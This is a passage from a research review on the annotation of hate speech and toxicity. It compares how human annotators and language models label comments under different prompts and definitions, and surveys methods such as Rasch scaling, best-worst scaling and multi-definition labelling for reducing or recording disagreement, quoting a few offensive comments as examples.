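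| Mistral Large 3 | .92 | .68 | .47 | +8.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .46 | .35 | .34 | +11.0 | 9.5 |

The last column is an estimate of the standard deviation of each model's hate speech rate across the 12 set-ups. It combines the published effects of the three choices and ignores interactions between them.

Batching cut costs by about 76%, but it raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. A correction that works for one model could therefore make another model's rate less accurate.

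### Whether models vary more than people

Across the 12 set-ups, the standard deviation of prevalence in the models' labels was 5.6 points for offensive language and 5.7 for hate speech. For people, it was 3.3 and 2.7 points across Kern and colleagues' five layouts. Those layouts never asked for confidence scores, and excluding the model set-ups that asked for them lowers the models' figures to 4.6 and 5.1. Using these lower figures, the researchers conclude that task design affects models more than people, by a factor of 1.4 for offensive language and 1.9 for hate speech.

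That conclusion is uncertain because five human layouts are too few to estimate people's spread for hate speech precisely, and its wide confidence interval easily includes the models' 5.1 points. The models also differ widely. Five of the seven have an estimated spread of 2 to 3.5 points, close to the human figure, while Mistral Large 3 and the small Llama 3.1 8B raise the average. A team with a stable model may therefore see no more variation than it would with people, though it would have to test several set-ups to find out.

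The models' design effects are 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech, compared with 13 to 15 for people. The models' figures include variation from the choice of model, which has no equivalent in the human figures. Excluding that variation lowers them to 57.7 and 45.5. A team estimating the share of hate speech from a sample of 3,000 tweets would report a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points from sampling alone, but 17.7 points after including the choice of model and set-up.

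The choice of model matters so much partly because a team often uses only one. Models' hate speech rates had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, slightly less than the 8 points estimated earlier for individual crowdworkers. But when one model labels the whole dataset, no other annotators balance its tendency to mark too many or too few comments.

People and models also reacted differently when both questions appeared together. People used the offensive label 6.0 points less often, while models used it 2.7 points more often when that question came first. This isn't good evidence that the same layout has opposite effects on people and models, because people may have been saving a click, whereas models had to give a label for each concept.

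Asking models for their confidence raised offensive labels by 2.3 points, so it isn't a neutral way to find unstable labels. The researchers argue that confidence scores can't replace a comparison of set-ups. This is right for estimating prevalence, but too pessimistic for finding individual tweets with unstable labels. When a tweet whose hate speech label changed between GPT-5.4's set-ups is paired at random with one whose label didn't, the first has the lower average confidence about 93% of the time, compared with 68% for Llama 3.1 8B.

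### Adding a definition to the prompt

In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 16 prompts on the Michigan comments, some with the definition of toxicity that the crowdworkers had seen and some without a definition. The prompts also varied in length, in whether they asked for a label or a numerical score, and in whether they asked for an explanation.

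With the definition, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 73.1%, but PaLM2's fell from 82.7% to 81.1%, and that of Falcon7b, a small open model, fell from 31.4% to 24.2%. All three models date from 2023. The accuracy figures are easy to misread because only 17.1% of the comments counted as toxic in this version of the data, so marking none of them as toxic would have been 82.9% accurate. A model that marks too many comments as toxic can therefore become more accurate just by marking fewer, whether or not it applies the definition better.

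For ChatGPT and PaLM2, the answer format mattered more than the definition. Asking for a score instead of a label lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 5.4 points and PaLM2's by 6.3. Asking Falcon7b to explain its answers raised the share of comments it called toxic from 78.4% to 91.6%.

Newer models show the same mixture of gains and losses. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compared seven models on four hate speech datasets, with and without each dataset's own definition of hate speech. Six were "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers, and the seventh was CoPE, which is trained to apply any policy a user supplies. The paper measured agreement with the datasets' labels by macro-F1, which weights the hateful and non-hateful classes equally. Adding the definition significantly improved agreement in 8 of the 28 comparisons, significantly reduced it in 8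 and made no clear difference in 12. CoPE scored about 2 points lower with the definition on every dataset.

A definition can change many of a model's labels without changing its overall score much. On one dataset, the definition changed 19.1% of a small model's labels but changed its macro-F1 by only 0.7 points. Among the six decision models, the definition changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of labels, depending on the model and dataset.

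In an early experiment, Paschalides and colleagues gave the models one general definition of hate speech for all four datasets. Macro-F1 changed by between −8.3 and +23.6 points compared with giving no definition. The largest gain came from one of the weakest models, on a dataset where merely offensive posts count as non-hateful. The definition excludes profanity and general insults, so it probably stopped the model from labeling many of those posts as hateful. The researchers left this experiment out of their main analysis and didn't test the differences for significance. None of the datasets' annotators had used this definition, so a better score doesn't establish that a model applied it correctly.

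*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* shows more clearly what particular clauses do, using HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to check specific abilities, such as recognising threats. A clause explaining that offensive attacks on someone's personality or opinions aren't hate speech cut Mistral 7B's error rate on misleading but non-hateful cases from 34.8% to 23.3%. The same clause made the model miss more disguised or indirect hate speech, with errors rising from about 20% to 29%, so it seems to have made the model less likely to call anything hate speech.

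More information didn't always help. Llama 3 8B scored 84.8 on HateCheck without a definition and 76.7 with HateCheck's own definition. The researchers suspect that the model had seen the test cases in training. If so, it may have done well without a definition because it had partly learned the answers.

### Replacing one definition with another

Adding a definition can only change a model's labels if they didn't already fit it, so replacing the definition with a different one is a more direct test. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on five datasets of toxic or hateful comments, giving them either the dataset's own definition or one from a different task.

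The models marked more comments when the definition was broader. With two narrow definitions of hate speech, the share of comments they marked was 7 and 12 percentage points lower than in the datasets' labels. With a broad definition covering disruptive behaviour in online games, it was 13 points higher. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% under all the substituted definitions, so a team couldn't have used it to notice that the definition was wrong.

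The correct definition improved accuracy only slightly, from 80.3% without a definition to 82.0%. One of the wrong definitions did just as well, at 82.6%. Definitions and examples together corrected only 34.8% of the errors models made without them. The researchers attribute this to concepts the models learned in training, which a prompt can't easily override. To support this explanation, they asked each model to explain the concept in its own words. Models whose explanations resembled a dataset's definition tended to match that dataset's labels better (partial correlation .41, with a confidence interval from .15 to .62).

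This explanation resembles the one suggested for the Michigan crowdworkers, who seem to have relied partly on everyday meanings. But an "error" here is any disagreement with the dataset's labels, which may not follow the definition either. One of the five datasets was Davidson's, and new annotators given its definition by Korre and colleagues chose quite different labels, so even a model that applied the definition perfectly would still have made some of these "errors".

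Casanova and colleagues also conclude that the definition matters more than the model. They compare a 17-point range in accuracy across definitions, which they illustrate with a single dataset, with an average range of 5 points across models. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 82.6% across definitions and from 76.8% to 82.3% across models, so the two choices mattered about equally.

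Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, examined whether the right individual labels change when the criterion for harm changes. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same texts under three criteria: harmful wording, harmful intent, and instructions that someone could follow to cause harm. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it should be unsafe under the second criterion and safe under the third. Llama 3.1 70B marked it unsafe under both.

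For texts where intent and instructions should have produced different labels, the models got both labels right for 6% to 53% of them, depending on the model and dataset. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. A model that gave the same answer under both criteria would score zero on these texts, but could do well on each criterion separately if most texts in the dataset had the same correct label under both.

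The labels treated as correct were estimates. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each text on six features, and a fixed formula converted the scores into labels. Five people labelled 200 of the texts under the same three criteria. Their majority label matched the estimated label 84% of the time on intent and 98% on instructions, so mistakes in the estimated labels can't explain most of the models' failures. Individuals matched it 80% and 92% of the time. If their disagreements on the two criteria were independent, one person would match both labels about 74% of the time (0.80 × 0.92). The article doesn't report this figure directly, and some of the 200 texts had the same correct label under both criteria, so the comparison with the models is rough. Still, it suggests people separate these two criteria considerably better than the models did.

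### Following a definition and labelling as people would

A model can apply a definition consistently but still apply it differently from people. To check consistency, a team can repeat the task, change the set-up, and see whether the labels that should change with the definition do change. To check whether the model labels comments as people would, the team has to compare the model's labels with those of people who had the same instructions.

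In 2023, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT the three definitions that the Michigan crowdworkers had used. When they repeated the task with yes-or-no answers and randomness turned off, the model's labels were nearly the same each time (alpha of .97 or .98). But its toxicity labels matched the crowdworkers' majority for only 75% of comments, slightly less than if it had marked none of them as toxic.

ChatGPT also differed from the crowdworkers in treating hateful and offensive comments almost as subsets of toxic ones. When the prompt asked for an explanation, ChatGPT labeled 46% of the comments toxic, twice the crowdworkers' share. This included 99% of the comments it labeled hateful and 97% of those it labeled offensive. Of the comments that crowdworkers labeled hateful or offensive, they labeled only about three-quarters toxic.

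This difference may be partly because ChatGPT answered about one concept at a time and couldn't compare the three as the crowdworkers could. Some of the crowdworkers' mismatches may also be due to close votes.

In some cases, ChatGPT may have followed the definition more closely than the crowdworkers did. It labelled a comment that called a "Mr. Graham" a traitor as offensive and toxic but not hateful, because the insult was aimed at one person and not a group. There is little evidence that the crowdworkers applied this criterion. ChatGPT didn't apply it consistently either, but a model that did would have disagreed with the crowdworkers because it followed the instructions they were given.

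Much newer models can also score well on clear test cases and poorly on ordinary comments. In Paschalides and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6 Sol received each dataset's definition and reached a macro-F1 of .976 on HateCheck, but only .682 on a collection of real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, many of which it labelled differently from the human annotators. Noise in the human labels can't fully explain the lower score, because a much smaller model scored .801 on the same comments. GPT-6 Sol may have seen HateCheck in training, so its high score there doesn't prove that it can apply any definition.

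Wessel and colleagues compared people's and models' labels of news articles under several definitions, and the models' labels usually changed more. A comparable experiment with toxic comments would need people and models to label the same comments under each definition. If a new definition raised the share of comments labeled toxic by 5 percentage points for people and 15 for a model, a team that used the model to predict people's labels would overestimate the effect threefold.

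## Reducing the variation or recording it

Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but a team still has to decide what its guidelines should say and how to handle the remaining disagreement. Some methods make annotators' answers more alike or correct for differences between them. Others leave the labels unchanged and show users of the dataset how much the labels depend on the instructions.

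### Choosing the criteria for a definition

A definition such as "attacks a group" leaves annotators to decide which groups count and how bad the attack has to be. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, list five things that a designer should settle, or deliberately leave open, before annotation starts:

- which groups can be targets
- whether attacks on a society's dominant group count, and on what terms
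- whether it matters who is speaking, for example a politician or a member of the group
- how the text has to refer to the group (through a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur)
- what the text could lead to, from an insult to discrimination, hatred or violence

Of the 20 English datasets compared with this list, 18 specify target groups, but only five make clear whether dominant groups count, and none mentions the speaker. Annotators have to fill these gaps themselves and may do so differently.

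The researchers give "Women really have a horrible sense of fashion with their white sneakers!" as an example of a mild insult. Its label depends on what the dataset is for. The middle column of the table applies their summary of Dutch law, and the right-hand column applies an invented rule for a forum meant to be welcoming.

| Question | Finding posts that may break Dutch law | Keeping a forum welcoming |
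|---|---|---|
| Does gender count? | Yes | Yes |
| Do dominant groups count? | Yes | No, but women aren't one |
| Does the speaker matter? | Annotators note a political or artistic context | No |
| Does the text refer to the group? | Yes, it names women | Yes |
| Is the possible consequence serious enough? | No, because a mere insult doesn't count for gender | Yes, because any insult to a group counts |
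| **Label** | Not hate speech | Hate speech |

If the comment were about a religious group's shoes, the label in the middle column would change too, because the exception for insults covers only gender. Few annotators would guess this exception from the words "hate speech".

Annotators work through the criteria as a series of questions and stop at the first "no". If the team records where each person stopped, it can distinguish an annotator who thinks women can't be a target from one who finds the remark too mild. Khurana and colleagues also show how to leave one criterion open. A team studying whom people regard as possible victims of hate speech can ask annotators for their own views on that and set rules for the other criteria. The dataset then contains both opinions and answers based on rules, but its users know which answers are opinions.

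The method should reduce variation that comes from gaps in a definition, but Khurana and colleagues didn't run an annotation experiment to measure how much it helps. It also does little to settle how severe a comment must be to count. The researchers point out that "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence, and a team has to specify whether both count. Annotators could also disagree about whether the remark about sneakers is an insult or a joke.

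### Piloting the guidelines and training annotators

Designers can't foresee every gap in their guidelines, so many teams have annotators label a small sample, discuss the comments they disagree on, and then revise the guidelines. A German project described in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) had 208 disagreements over its first 2,209 examples. One problem was which migrants count as a protected group. The revised guidelines protect only migrant groups with a history of marginalisation or discrimination in German-speaking countries. An expert then reviewed the first batch and changed labels to match.

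The team had narrowed its definition as well as explaining it better, so without the corrections from the second pass, its dataset would have contained labels from two definitions under the same name.

Agreement usually rises after a team revises its guidelines, but the cause is hard to identify. In *HarmPot* (2024), three annotators judged how much offline harm each social media post could cause. Their agreement was .25 in a first round with about 500 posts and .53 in a second, after the team had merged overlapping categories, added new ones and clarified the guidelines. By then the team also had more practice with the task. A stricter test would have one group of new annotators label comments using the old guidelines and another group label the same comments using the revised ones.

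Some of the reported gains in agreement can't be confirmed from the published figures. *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data* (2018) reports an alpha of .49 among four annotators before a revision and agreement of about 72% among crowdworkers after it, and calls the later figures significantly higher. But the 72% appears to be raw agreement, not corrected for chance. It corresponds to a kappa of .44 if chance agreement was 50% and .58 if it was 33%, so agreement may have risen or fallen.

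Better evidence comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had people and 13 language models classify texts from 14 published studies. When they clarified a codebook that left too much open, agreement rose among people and between people and the more capable models. Practice is less likely to explain the change for the models, because they don't normally remember what they labelled before. The texts were political, so the gain may be a different size for toxic comments.

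The three human coders in that study deliberately avoided discussing difficult cases because they thought discussion could produce shared interpretations that nobody writes down. In ordinary piloting, people who have argued about borderline comments for weeks may agree for reasons that aren't in the guidelines. A later team that has only the guidelines can't reproduce their labels. This may partly explain why agreement fell when a company applied the guidelines from *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks*. Teams should therefore test the final guidelines on people who took no part in the discussions.

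*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) advises that two rounds of training are usually sufficient and recommends a kappa of at least .8. The students who labelled the data for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) had detailed instructions and three rounds of training, but their alpha for toxicity was .56. A general rule about the number of rounds is not much use for a concept like toxicity. Checking which comments still divide annotators after each round, and whether a new rule could settle them, is more informative.

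Nakamura and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to find such comments. The texts that divided their human coders also tended to divide the models, so a team can have several models label a large collection and then have people review the texts that received different labels. This method misses ambiguous texts that the models all label the same way, such as a coded insult that every model labels harmless.

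### Replacing one broad label with several narrow ones

Two people may disagree about whether a tweet is "toxic" because one is thinking of swearing and the other of prejudice. Asking about each separately should remove this variation. In *It's Not Just Hate*, Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022) used six labels for 40,136 American and British tweets about immigration. Four labels cover incivility (profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination) and two cover intolerance (discrimination and hostility).

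Discrimination was the most common label, applied to 10,437 tweets (26%), while profanity applied to 4,074 (about 10%). A single label would have hidden this difference. With separate labels, a researcher who wants to know how often people attack immigrants can leave out tweets that merely swear at the government, and another who studies rudeness can keep them.

Bianchi and colleagues don't establish that annotators agree more on narrow labels. They trained ten students until alpha reached .68 or more for two weeks in a row, and no comparison group used a single broad label. The students originally marked hateful speech, dehumanisation, serious threats and threats to democracy separately, but there were too few examples to train a classifier on each, so the researchers merged them into "hostility". They acknowledge that annotators might have interpreted the tweets differently if asked to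 label "hostility" directly.

An older study suggests the opposite. In *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content*, Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues (2016) asked raters whether Yahoo comments were clean or abusive. If a comment was abusive, raters labeled it as hate speech, derogatory language or profanity, and could choose more than one.

| Raters | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
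| Trained staff | Clean or abusive | 92.2% | .843 |
| Trained staff | Kind of abuse | 60.3% | .456 |
| Crowdworkers | Clean or abusive | 86.7% | .401 |
| Crowdworkers | Kind of abuse | 40.5% | .213 |

Kappa fell by nearly half in both groups when the question became more specific, probably in part because of the categories. The instructions define derogatory language as an attack on an individual or group that is not hate speech, so raters who agreed that a comment was abusive still had to decide whether it was hate speech, a category whose boundary is disputed.

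The effect of training is harder to judge from the table. The figures for the first question imply that staff marked roughly half the comments as abusive (46% or 54%), while crowdworkers marked about 13% or 87%. Either the two groups saw different mixtures of comments or they had very different thresholds. Such uneven answers would lower kappa even if the crowdworkers had been just as careful, so the gap between .843 and .401 probably overstates the effect of training.

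Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, propose never asking annotators about "hate speech", because people have different thresholds for it. One of their examples, from a Maltese news site, complains that Malta "has not got the room to keep receiving these people". Annotators may never agree on whether that is hate speech, but they can more easily say whether it is negative about migrants and how it conveys this. In a pilot, annotators agreed more when they answered several layers of such questions than when they gave a yes-or-no label for hate speech.

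Narrower questions seem to help only if they are also easier to answer. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, annotators judged separately what a comment referred to and its valence, or how positive or negative it was. Agreement (alpha) was .57 to .59 for reference and .43 to .49 for valence. Splitting the task didn't remove the disagreement, but it showed that most of it was about valence, so rules about tone would have helped more than additional rules about which groups count.

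If a platform needs one decision per comment, somebody also has to recombine the labels. They must choose between counting comments with any of the labels and counting only those with all of them, the same choice the Michigan data illustrated.

### Putting comments and annotators on one scale

Instead of trying to make annotators equally strict, a team can estimate how strict each one is and correct for it. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, did this with 50,070 comments and 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, on matters such as respect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. A Rasch model, a method that educational testers use to score exams, then combined the answers into one score running from supportive speech to calls for genocide:

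log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- pₖ is the probability that an annotator chooses answer k, and pₖ₋₁ the probability of the next milder answer.
- θ is the comment's hate speech score.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. Few comments support genocide, so that question has a high δ.
- α is the annotator's "severity". The name is confusing, because Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, explain that people with a higher α are less likely to mark a comment as hateful.
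- τₖ is the difficulty of moving from answer k−1 to answer k.

Suppose a comment has a score of 1, and annotators answer a yes-or-no question about it with δ and τ both at zero. An annotator with an α of 1 has log-odds of 1 − 1 = 0 and says yes half the time. One with an α of −1 has log-odds of 1 − (−1) = 2 and says yes 88% of the time. The model predicts disagreement between them, so their disagreement isn't evidence of poor data.

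Suppose two comments each get "yes" from half their annotators, but the first comment's annotators have an α of 1 and the second's have an α of −1. An ordinary average would rate the comments equally hateful. The model scores the first at 1 and the second at −1, because a "yes" from someone who rarely says yes is stronger evidence.

The model can distinguish a lenient annotator from a mild batch of comments only if annotators label some of the same comments. Each worker therefore labelled 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a common reference set, and each ordinary comment went to four workers in different combinations.

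Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the comment scores, meaning that about 6% of the variation in scores is measurement error. This reliability is high for hate speech, but two features of the study helped raise it. The researchers deliberately collected comments from across the whole range, and comments that differ greatly are easier to rank. Their model also treats a person's ten answers about a comment as separate evidence, although someone who misreads a joke as an attack is likely to get several of them wrong at once.

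A single severity estimate (α) per person can't describe someone who is strict about some comments and lenient about others. Sachdeva and colleagues report that annotators in this dataset were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about groups they belonged to. Correcting for each annotator's average severity doesn't remove this difference. The researchers also removed almost a quarter of the annotators for reasons including working too fast, extreme severity, and answers that were much more or less erratic than the model predicted. Most were probably careless, though an annotator with an unusual but consistent view of hate speech could also look erratic.

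None of the other nine questions produced as much agreement as the one that asked directly about hate speech, and alpha was below .5 for all ten. The direct question had only three answer options, while the others had five, which may be part of the reason. Agreement rose on every question when the researchers merged some of the answers, for example by reducing the five levels for violence to two.

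### Choosing the most and least offensive comment

Asking annotators to compare comments is another way to avoid relying on their individual thresholds for offensiveness. A strict annotator and a lenient one may disagree about whether a comment is offensive but still pick the same comment as the worst of four. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) used this approach, called best-worst scaling, to score 6,000 Reddit comments in *Ruddit*. Annotators saw four comments at a time and chose the most and the least offensive. A comment's score is the proportion of times annotators chose it as most offensive minus the proportion of times they chose it as least offensive.

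In an invented example, six people judge one set of four:

| Comment | Most offensive | Least offensive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that helped." | 0 | 5 | (0 − 5) / 6 = −0.83 |
| "I don't follow your argument." | 0 | 1 | (0 − 1) / 6 = −0.17 |
| "Only an idiot would write this." | 2 | 0 | (2 − 0) / 6 = 0.33 |
| "Nobody would miss you if you died." | 4 | 0 | (4 − 0) / 6 = 0.67 |

Each answer settles the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving open only the two comments in the middle. In *Ruddit*, every comment appeared in eight different sets and six people judged each set, which gave 48 judgements per comment. The method should also reduce the influence of what annotators have just read. After reading many vile comments, someone may stop calling mild insults offensive but still rank them as more offensive than a thank-you.

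Alpha isn't suitable for these data, because disagreement about two similar comments is useful evidence that they are close. Hada and colleagues instead randomly split the answers for each set into two halves, used each half to score all the comments, and correlated the results. Over 100 splits, the average correlation was .88 for the scores and .86 for the ranks.

Those figures are for half the data. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reliability would be about .94 for the full set of judgements but only about .23 for a single judgement, which is within the range of Ross and colleagues' alphas. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the reliability evidently comes from collecting 48 judgements. Splitting the answers within each set also slightly inflates the result. If a moderately rude comment happened to appear mostly beside very rude ones, its score would be too low in both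 halves, and the correlation wouldn't reveal the error.

Best-worst scaling has no score that means "not offensive". Annotators have to pick the most offensive comment even from a set of four polite ones, so a team can't estimate the prevalence of offensive comments from the scores without choosing a cut-off. A comment's score also depends on which other comments are in the collection.

### Why the definition still matters

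Both methods remove or bypass differences in strictness between annotators who have the same instructions, but neither can remove an effect that the instructions have on every annotator.

Suppose annotators compare "Hell yes, what a damn good idea" with "People like you don't belong in this country". They will pick the first as more offensive if the definition is about obscene language, and the second if it is about hurting or excluding people. If annotators agreed perfectly under each definition, split-half reliability would be perfect both times, even though the order of the comments had reversed. Hada and colleagues gave annotators a broad definition that covered hurtful remarks, hostility, name-calling and bullying, and encouraged them to follow their instincts. The researchers had also answered about 5% of the questions in advance, and they discarded all the work of anyone who matched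 fewer than 70% of those answers. They say that their scores aren't the only correct ones.

A change in threshold would also disappear from a Rasch scale. If new instructions made every annotator one unit readier to say yes, and the researchers centred the new scale at zero as before, the comments could have the same scores as under the old instructions. The ten questions are also a definition. They put genocide at the top of the scale, and none of them covers, for example, whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion. If some had, the same annotators would have produced a different order. To measure the effect of the instructions, a team would have to assign two versions at random, link them through common comments and add a term for the version to the model.

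### Labelling a subset under several definitions

If the choice of definition remains open to argument, a team can show how much the labels depend on it. The team labels the whole collection under its main definition, then has separate groups of annotators label a random subset under two or three alternatives. This shows readers the variation but doesn't reduce it.

The alternative definitions should be ones that other people use. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) notes that some messages that count as hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's dataset are only derogatory or offensive under the guidelines of Nobata's or Davidson's team. Someone who publishes a rate of hate speech under one of these definitions could also report what the rate would have been under the others.

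The range is most useful for checking a conclusion. In this invented example, a researcher compares two platforms, using 2,000 comments from each:

| Definition of hate speech | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on ethnic, religious and similar groups | 6% | 9% |
| The same, plus attacks on political groups | 15% | 12% |
| Any insult to a group | 24% | 21% |

Sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce any of these differences. A researcher who used only the narrow definition would report that platform B has more hate speech, and one who used either of the others would report the opposite. If B had shown the higher rate in all three rows, the choice of definition would have changed the percentages but not the conclusion.

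A range covers only the definitions that the team tried, so it is not a confidence interval. A team can widen it by choosing extreme definitions or narrow it by choosing similar ones, so it is better to choose them before seeing any labels. Korre and colleagues' relabelling of old comments comes close to this method but lacks the figure a reader would need most, the share of comments marked under each definition.

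Language models could label the subset much more cheaply, but the experiment with news articles suggests that they might give a wider range than human labelers would. A few hundred human labels per definition would be a useful check.

Nakamura and colleagues propose a different kind of range, for texts that remain ambiguous under a single codebook. They use disagreement among models as a sign of ambiguity and calculate bounds for a study's results without assuming that every text has one true label. For example, if all the models label 10% of comments harmful and disagree about another 8%, the share of harmful comments could be put anywhere from 10% to 18%. Because every model has the same codebook, these bounds don't include the effect of changing the definition, so a careful study might report both ranges.

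### Publishing the instructions and the individual labels

Even a team that can use only one definition can publish what it asked annotators. *CrowdWorkSheets* is a list of questions for people who release datasets. Díaz and colleagues ask them what the precise instructions were, how they chose the wording, how the individual answers relate to the final labels, and whether a change in any definition would make the dataset less useful. The last question matters for legal definitions and platform policies, which may change while a dataset is still in use.

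They illustrate the list with an imaginary project that labels 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The researchers each label 50 tweets themselves, then try slightly different instructions in several small pilots and keep the wording with the least reported confusion. The list has no question about the labels collected under the rejected wordings. A team that runs such pilots on the same tweets already has some evidence of how much the wording affects the labels, and publishing it would take almost no extra work.

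Other researchers need individual labels, not just one final label per comment, to replace a majority vote with a different rule, estimate how strict each annotator was, or find the comments that divided people. Even individual labels don't always suffice. Bianchi and colleagues publish theirs, but their annotators settled every disagreement in meetings, and nobody can reconstruct those discussions from the original answers.

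Some datasets contain only tweet IDs because of platform rules. About a quarter of the tweets in Bianchi and colleagues' dataset were already inaccessible when they published it, so the labels for those tweets are of little use to anyone else. Publishing annotators' personal details beside their labels could also allow readers to identify them. Díaz and colleagues recommend telling annotators in advance how a project will store and publish this information.

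No experiment has tested whether documentation prevents mistakes, and documentation can't help people who download a dataset without reading the instructions. But the discrepancy between Goyal and colleagues' two definitions of toxicity was discovered only because they had published their full template.

### Whether annotators should agree at all

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes a tweet that criticises men for calling their girlfriends insulting names and quotes the insults. Three annotators rated it not offensive, two rated it offensive, and none chose a rating in between. Some probably reacted to the insults and others to the tweet's criticism of the men. More careful reading wouldn't necessarily make them agree.

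A platform that removes comments needs to do more than record annotators' disagreement, because two people who post the same sentence should get the same decision, whichever moderator reads it. The platform should decide whether quoted insults count as offensive and have annotators apply that decision. Khurana and colleagues take this view of annotation for legal purposes, though they add that even judges differ on borderline cases.

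The argument against reducing disagreement is that it can erase the views of the people most affected. Díaz and colleagues warn that aggregation may exclude the views of minorities. Suppose that 20% of annotators recognise a comment as a coded insult to their group and nobody else does. The chance that at least three of five randomly chosen annotators recognise it is only about 6%. With 50 annotators per comment, a majority for "insult" would be practically impossible. The final dataset would label the comment "harmless" and give its users no reason to doubt that label.

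Discussion could help, because one person who understands the insult can explain it to the other four. Bianchi and colleagues defend their meetings by saying that every annotator was heard. Sometimes the group settled on a label that no member had originally chosen. The dataset's users can't tell whether the members had all learned something or had compromised on an answer nobody believed in.

The *HarmPot* researchers first tried to raise agreement between annotators. After agreement had risen to .53, they held group discussions to find out why annotators still differed. Most of the disagreements seemed reasonable to them, so they decided to publish the individual labels instead of trying to raise agreement further. This makes sense if annotators hold different views that they can explain, but it wouldn't justify leaving confusing instructions as they are.

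Zhang and Çöltekin offer a way to pick out comments on which people take opposite sides:

opposition index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of annotators who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. For the tweet about girlfriends, the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. With one low, one high and three middle ratings, it would be 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. A high index suggests two opposing groups of annotators, while the second set of ratings looks more like uncertainty about one answer.

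The index doesn't prove that the camps are real, because people who click carelessly can also end up at opposite ends, and so can people who waver, as Abercrombie and colleagues' participants did. A team that wants to be sure has to ask the same people twice. Teams also can't easily predict from the text which comments will divide people. In Zhang and Çöltekin's tests, the best correlations between predicted and actual disagreement were .39 for offensiveness, .45 for hate speech and .31 for toxicity.

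A team can resolve most of the dispute by following Röttger and colleagues' advice to decide what the labels are for. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, applies that advice to an imaginary dataset about hate towards sexual minorities, where annotators would answer opinion questions if the labels were for research and follow strict rules if they were for moderation. Díaz and colleagues, who stress the value of annotators' experience, also accept that a dataset about a platform's policies may need instructions that stop annotators from relying on that experience.

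Researchers disagree about who should apply the rules. Bhandari thinks that a precise codebook makes annotators' backgrounds less important, so almost anyone can do the work. Khurana and colleagues consider it vital to include members of the groups that a definition protects, because they are more likely to notice subtle attacks. The second view is more convincing because, as Cercas Curry and colleagues argued, written instructions can't replace the experience of being a target. People from those groups should also have a say in writing the rules, since consistent annotators will reproduce any omission in them.

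A team that wants both to reduce variation and to record it can ask two questions, preferably of different people. The remark about women's sneakers doesn't count as hate speech under the Dutch rules, and every trained annotator should label it that way. Some women will still find it insulting, and a survey can record how many do without treating either answer as a mistake.
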